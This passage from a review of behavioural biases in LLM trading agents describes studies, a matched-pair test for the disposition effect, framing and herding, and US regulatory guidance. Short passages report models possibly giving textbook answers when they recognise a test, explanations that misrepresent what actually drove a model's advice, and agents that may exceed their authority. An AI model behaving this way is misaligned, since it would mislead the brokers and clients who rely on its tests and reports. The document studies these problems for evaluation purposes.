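But much of the evidence comes from HedgeFundAgent, whose returns were identical to two decimal places under all five models, on all four assets. A fixed rule or an error in the runs seems a more likely cause than Qian and colleagues' explanation, which is that the agent's hierarchy smooths out differences between models. Smoothing would make the returns similar, but not identical for two months. Without HedgeFundAgent, average returns on BioMarin varied by about 9 points across frameworks and 11 across models, so the framework and the model mattered about equally. In TradeAgent, changing only the model moved the return on Tesla by 61 points.

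The study measured returns and trading style, not biases. Qian and colleagues suggest that memory made two of the frameworks more cautious, but the four frameworks differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate memory's effect. Luck could also explain much of the result, because the trading lasted only two months.

*TrustTrade* (2026) comes closer to changing one part at a time. It kept GPT-4o-mini as the model and added stages to the team, from analysts to a researcher, a trader and a risk manager. Results moved from high risk and high return toward a more even balance, though not steadily with each added stage. This shows that a team can change how much risk the same model takes, but it doesn't show whether the model makes fewer mistakes.

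Barton and colleagues ran the opposite comparison, replaying 416 real trading situations with different leading models. Decision quality didn't differ measurably between models, but some models' choices were much more stable than others'. This fits the view that the scaffold matters more than the model, although short-term returns are so noisy that a real difference in quality would be hard to detect.

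### Created or only revealed?

A scaffold creates a bias when it tells the agent to behave that way, as with the loss-averse persona that produced a λ of 3.00. It reveals a bias when it only supplies an input and the bias comes from the model. Barton and colleagues' agents favored the listed assets without being told to, so the list brought out a tendency the model had already acquired at some stage of training. A company can remove the first kind of bias by deleting the instruction, but the second may return whenever the software supplies an input that triggers it.

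Narrow forecast ranges and extrapolation seem to come mostly from the models tested. Both appeared under Yee and Koh's rational persona, and GPT-4o showed both when Chen and colleagues simply gave it past returns. A scaffold can strengthen or weaken extrapolation, but extrapolation doesn't seem to require one.

The disposition effect is the hardest to classify, because no study has kept the model, the market and the instructions the same and changed only what the agent knows about its purchases. An experiment could do this with three versions. The first would show each holding's gain or loss, the second would list the original trades and leave the agent to work it out, and the third would show only quantities and current prices. If the agent had no persona and purchase prices were assigned at random, any extra selling of winners in the first version compared with the third would have to come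 from the purchase information. Running each version twice, with the agent making its forecast before placing its order and then after, would also test Ouyang and Sui's explanation of why their agents' trades followed their forecasts.

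## How should an agent that manages money be tested for bias?

The most informative test is to change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the price a client paid for a share, and see whether the agent's orders change. A broker can do this cheaply with the whole agent, including its memory, tools and safeguards. Some errors appear only when many agents trade at once, so brokers also need to test agents together. The US regulator FINRA suggests regular checks for bias but leaves firms to decide what to check.

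### Biased compared with what?

Researchers usually compare a model's choices with expected utility. But an agent acts for a client, so they could also judge it by the client's own preferences or by its mandate (the written instructions that limit what it may do), and these standards can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a client with $500,000 in savings gives an agent $10,000 to manage. The client weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (a λ of 2), and the mandate forbids any position that could lose more than $20 in a month. For one month, the agent can hold cash or put the money in one of two funds, each equally likely to gain or lose value.

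| Choice | Possible gain | Possible loss | Average result | Value to the client at λ = 2 | Allowed by the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | $150 | $100 | +$25 | −$25 | No |
| Fund B | $60 | $25 | +$17.50 | +$5 | No |
| Cash | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |

Fund A has the highest expected utility, because the amounts are so small compared with the client's savings that little matters besides the average result. Fund B best fits the client's own preferences. The mandate allows only cash, so an agent that followed it would look loss-averse to a researcher who saw only its choice.

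An agent should be tested first against its mandate, because it has no authority to go beyond it. Where the mandate leaves a choice, the standard should be the client's attitude to risk, even if that includes loss aversion. Expected utility is still useful for catching inconsistencies that no client would ask for, such as changing a choice when only the wording of the payoffs changes. Bayes' rule applies whatever the client prefers, because no client wants an agent to misjudge probabilities.

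### Do agents follow the client's preferences?

Most of the evidence comes from models that recommend portfolios but don't trade. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. They used simpler statistical models to find which client details predicted the recommendations. For most of the language models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The full-sized GPT-5.4 used a wider range of details.

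Ross and Lo argue that good advice can't depend mainly on one answer. A client who needs the money for tuition next spring should hold cash even if they enjoy risk, and US suitability standards require advisers to consider such needs. The claim isn't obvious, because in the simplest expected-utility model of investing, which leaves out these needs, the best share to hold in stocks depends on the investor's risk aversion and not on wealth or time horizon.

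Relying on one answer is also risky because people don't answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 about their willingness to take risk, and 41 percent changed their answer. The researchers gave seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of these households and changed only the risk answer. This moved the recommended share in stocks by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, while repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

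The models respond to a client's stated preference, perhaps too strongly. One step on the survey's four-step scale moved their advice by about 20 to 28 points, while the stock holdings of households one step apart differed by about 10. Households' holdings are a weak standard, though, since many people rarely adjust them.

Bakshi and colleagues tried two remedies. Warning the models that answers to the risk question are unreliable made the advice steadier for most of them. But for clients who had refused to take any risk, it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4 to 22 percent, which overrides what they said. Asking the client about a changed answer worked better. When the new answer was one step away from the previous one, the advice moved by 33.5 points if the client wasn't asked, but by only 1.9 points if the client was asked and said the change was a mistake. If the client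 confirmed the change, the advice moved at least as far as it had without the question. This was a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and scripted clear replies.

Models don't always distinguish between risk preferences. *AlphaAgents* (2025), a paper on a stock-picking system, reports that agents told to seek risk gave nearly the same answers as those told to be risk-neutral. Models also have default attitudes to risk. According to *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), Llama tends to be cautious and GPT moderately aggressive. If a client states no preference, the agent may trade on its model's default.

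### A matched-pair test for the disposition effect

A matched pair avoids most of the argument over standards. If two versions of an account differ only in something that is irrelevant under all three, the agent should trade the same way in both. For the disposition effect, that detail is the purchase price. A broker could run the test like this:

1. Write 100 scenarios, each with an account, recent news and invented companies. In every account, two holdings of equal size, X and Y, trade at $70, and both have traded at $50 and at $90 in the past year. Make selling X a close call, because an agent that always or never sells it can't show a difference.
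2. Make two versions of each scenario. In one, the client bought X at $50 and Y at $90. In the other, the client bought X at $90 and Y at $50. This keeps the account's total gain the same. Make the account tax-free, so that the purchase price doesn't affect the tax bill.
3. Put X's $50 price before its $90 price in half the scenarios and after it in the other half. Otherwise a gain would always go with a longer or shorter holding period.
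4. Run each version ten times through the whole agent, starting from a fresh copy of the account each time. That makes 2,000 runs.
5. For each scenario, calculate how often the agent sold X when it was at a gain, minus how often it sold X at a loss.
6. Average the 100 differences and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval:

average difference ± 1.98 × s / √100

Here s is the standard deviation of the 100 differences. If s is 20 percentage points, the interval extends about 4 points on either side of the average. X trades at $70 in both versions, so a gain can't also signal that the share is overpriced, as it often did in Ouyang and Sui's markets.

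The broker should compare the interval with a limit below which a difference is too small to matter. The limit should reflect what the bias costs the client, and the broker should set it before seeing any results. Suppose an account has 20 equal holdings, and 40 times a year it is a close call whether to sell one that has gained. A 5-percentage-point difference would mean about two extra sales a year. If replacing a holding costs 0.5 percent of its value, those sales would cost 0.05 percent of the account, or $25 a year on $50,000. A broker might accept that but choose a stricter limit for taxable accounts, where selling winners can also incur tax.

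The table shows invented results for four agents with a 5-point limit, all with s at 20 points.

| Agent | Scenarios | Sells X at a gain | Sells X at a loss | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 37% | 27% | 10 | 6 to 14 | Large enough to matter |
| B | 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 | −4 to 4 | Too small to matter |
| C | 100 | 33% | 30% | 3 | −1 to 7 | Inconclusive |
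| D | 1,000 | 32% | 30% | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Real, but too small to matter |

Agent C's result is the easiest to misread as showing no bias. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the true difference could be as large as 7 points, so the broker needs to test the agent on more scenarios before clearing it.

An agent that ignored everything in its prompt would also show no difference on the purchase-price test, so the broker should include pairs of prompts to which the agent ought to respond differently. For example, the company behind X might issue a profit warning in one version but not in the other. If the agent doesn't sell more often after the warning, its good score on the purchase-price test is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

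Testing an agent for bias is affordable. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $162 for 77,014 model replies, or about a fifth of a cent each. A trading agent's run would cost more because the agent reads more and uses tools, but even at a hundred times that price, 2,000 runs would cost about $400.

### The same test for framing and herding

To test for framing, suppose a client owns $10,000 of bonds in a struggling company, which offers to buy them back early. In the gain version, accepting returns exactly $8,000, and refusing gives an even chance of getting back $10,000 or $6,000. In the loss version, accepting loses exactly $2,000, and refusing gives an even chance of losing nothing or $4,000. Either choice is defensible, but the agent should accept equally often in both versions. The word "exactly" keeps the agent from reading "$8,000" as a minimum. The analysis is the same as for purchase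 prices, though the limit may differ. Chandramouli and Gernand used a limit of 10 points.

Herding is harder to test, because the experimenter has to remove any real information from other people's trades. In one version of the test, the data feed shows that 80 percent of other customers' orders for a share today were purchases, while in the other it shows that 80 percent were sales. Both versions include a note that these were automatic orders set up a year ago and that the current price already reflects them. Any difference in the agent's orders between the two versions is then copying without a good reason.

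A second pair should test whether the agent copies too little. Suppose the agent concludes from its own research that a share is a good buy, and such conclusions are right 70 percent of the time. In one version it sees nothing else, and in the other it also sees that three independent analysts, each right 70 percent of the time, call the share a bad buy. If good and bad shares are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the share is a good buy is 70 percent in the first version and about 16 percent in the second. An agent that buys equally often in both is ignoring useful information, even though it would pass the first herding test.

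### Recognized tests and remembered prices

A model that recognizes a classic experiment may give the textbook answer. Scenarios that look like routine account reviews reduce this risk. Researchers can also ask the model what a scenario reminds it of, as Saxena and colleagues did. However, a model may be influenced by an experiment it can't name.

Real price histories create another problem, because the model may have learned what happened next. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites a study by Benhenda that found models could recall exact S&P 500 prices from before their training cutoff. An agent that remembers which shares kept rising will hold on to its winners, and so may seem to have no disposition effect.

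*MemTrial* (2026) describes a simple way to check whether a model has memorized past market returns. It gave models only a date and asked how several asset classes had performed over the next 20 trading days. It did this for 129 dates from 2015 to 2026 and compared the answers with actual returns before and after each model's training cutoff. If a model's answers are accurate only for dates before its cutoff, it has probably memorized the returns.

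According to *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the cutoff date its developer reports. Prices from those months could make the model's memory look weaker than it is. Wang points out that comparing trading profits before and after the cutoff can't by itself separate leaked information from skill. Profits might also fall because the market changed.

Matched pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it. The model has the same memories in both versions, so remembering that X later rose should make it less likely to sell X in both. But if the memory is strong enough that the agent never sells X, it hides any bias. Invented companies are safer. Hiding real companies' names is less reliable, since one of the models discussed earlier stopped trading altogether when it wasn't given the names.

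### A thousand runs are not a thousand investors

Running one model many times shows how consistently it answers a particular prompt. It gives much less information about how the model will handle a new situation. Runs of the same scenario tend to agree, so they are worth fewer independent observations than their number suggests:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If r is 0.3, an invented value, 1,000 runs spread over ten scenarios give about as much information as 33 independent observations, and 1,000 runs spread over 100 scenarios give about as much as 270. The interval in the matched-pair test accounts for this correlation because it uses one difference per scenario.

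*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* mistakenly treats agents as independent in its statistical tests, which compare 16 agents with a trait to 16 without it. The agents in each set of 32 ran on the same model, traded the same five stocks in the same year and could see which trading methods the others used. A small p-value from such a test doesn't show that the result would hold in another year. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge a similar limit in their study, whose confidence intervals mostly reflect variation between repeated runs.

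### Rewording, updates and explanations

A result may depend on the wording of the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found little sign of this when they reworded their prompt in three ways. The average movement in a model's advice changed by 2.5 points at most. Chandramouli and Gernand's results were less stable. In their main comparison, which used only the original wording, GPT-4o never met their standard for a small framing effect. When they included paraphrases, which also gave some scenarios more weight, GPT-4o met the standard once it could read three information cards. Researchers should therefore test several wordings and decide in advance how to combine the results.

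Test results can also go out of date, because a developer may update a model without changing the name customers see. This may be why Chen and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o's forecast ranges changed between versions of their paper. The broker should record the exact model version, as Chandramouli and Gernand did, and repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or tools change. Keeping some scenarios unpublished would prevent later models from learning the answers.

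Changing a share's purchase price is a better test of whether that price affects an agent's decision to sell than asking the agent why it sold, because explanations can be misleading. In Ross and Lo's study, when GPT-5.4 could search the web, its explanations referred more explicitly to clients' debts, taxes and need for cash, but the portfolios it recommended to different clients became more alike. Search may have led the model to the same few attractive products. Someone who read only the explanations would have thought the advice had become more personal.

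### Test the whole agent

The same result is a reason to test the agent that customers will use. Web search improved diversification for all four models Ross and Lo tested and made recommendations more alike for three of them. A test without search would not have shown either change.

The test should use the broker's real prompts, typical customer instructions, and a memory filled by weeks of simulated trading. The model should get purchase prices only from the stored trading record, as it does for customers. If the software normally leaves them out, adding them for the test could create a bias that doesn't occur in real use.

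Trading software may also block or change the model's orders. *Agentic Trading* stresses the need for fixed safety limits that the model can't bypass. The broker should record each order both before and after those limits apply. If the limits block a biased order, the client is protected, but similar orders could get through if someone later changes the limits. Any fix also needs its own test, since a warning that made advice steadier in Bakshi and colleagues' study also pushed cautious clients into stocks.

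### Test many agents together

An agent can pass every individual test and still add to a problem in the market. Ross and colleagues found that when agents share leanings, adding more agents cannot reduce variance below a certain level, an effect nobody could detect by testing one agent.

If 1 percent of Robinhood's 29 million customers had agents that each sold $500 of the same stock one morning, together they would sell $145 million of it. That is far more than the normal daily trading in many small companies' stocks.

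A broker could test for this by giving the same day's news to agents managing a thousand different accounts, without letting them see one another's trades. It could then add one false story and measure how much their combined orders change. A second stage should let the orders move the price, because agents may react to price changes that other agents cause. This stage needs many repetitions, because the same set-up in Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets sometimes produced a bubble and sometimes a stable price.

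No broker can see what its competitors' agents would do. A regulator could give every broker the same scenarios and add up the orders their agents place, as central banks use common scenarios to test whether banks could survive a recession.

### What US regulators have said

The most detailed guidance is in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which states that FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as to any other technology. It suggests that firms test models for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, keep logs of prompts and answers, track model versions, and check regularly for errors or bias. It also warns that agents may exceed their authority and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit.

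FINRA's advice is optional and doesn't mention behavioral biases. FINRA uses "bias" so broadly that a firm could follow the advice without ever checking whether its agent sells winners too early.

FINRA published its next annual report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists suggested safeguards for agents, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down and no access to trading systems. A customer's trading agent couldn't work without that access, so the last suggestion is presumably meant for agents that firms use in their own operations.

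The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets and investment advisers, has been less specific. In October 2026, it announced that its examiners would focus on advisers' duties to clients and on emerging technologies, among other topics, but the announcement doesn't mention tests for trading agents (SEC, 2026). In June, two Democratic members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), had asked the SEC for its views on agents that trade for retail customers. According to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), they also asked what legal responsibilities brokers and AI developers have.

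Brokers' terms put most of the responsibility on customers. Robinhood (2026) states in a May notice that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect to their accounts. Customers have to check that their agents work as intended. The notice predates the agents that Robinhood began offering in September, which may have different terms.

Such terms may not settle who is legally responsible. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), US law has not yet established whether a fully autonomous agent that trades for a retail customer is giving "investment advice". If it is, whoever counts as the adviser could have a legal duty to act in the customer's best interest. It would then be much harder to justify leaving the testing to customers, who usually have one account and cannot rerun the same morning with a different purchase price.
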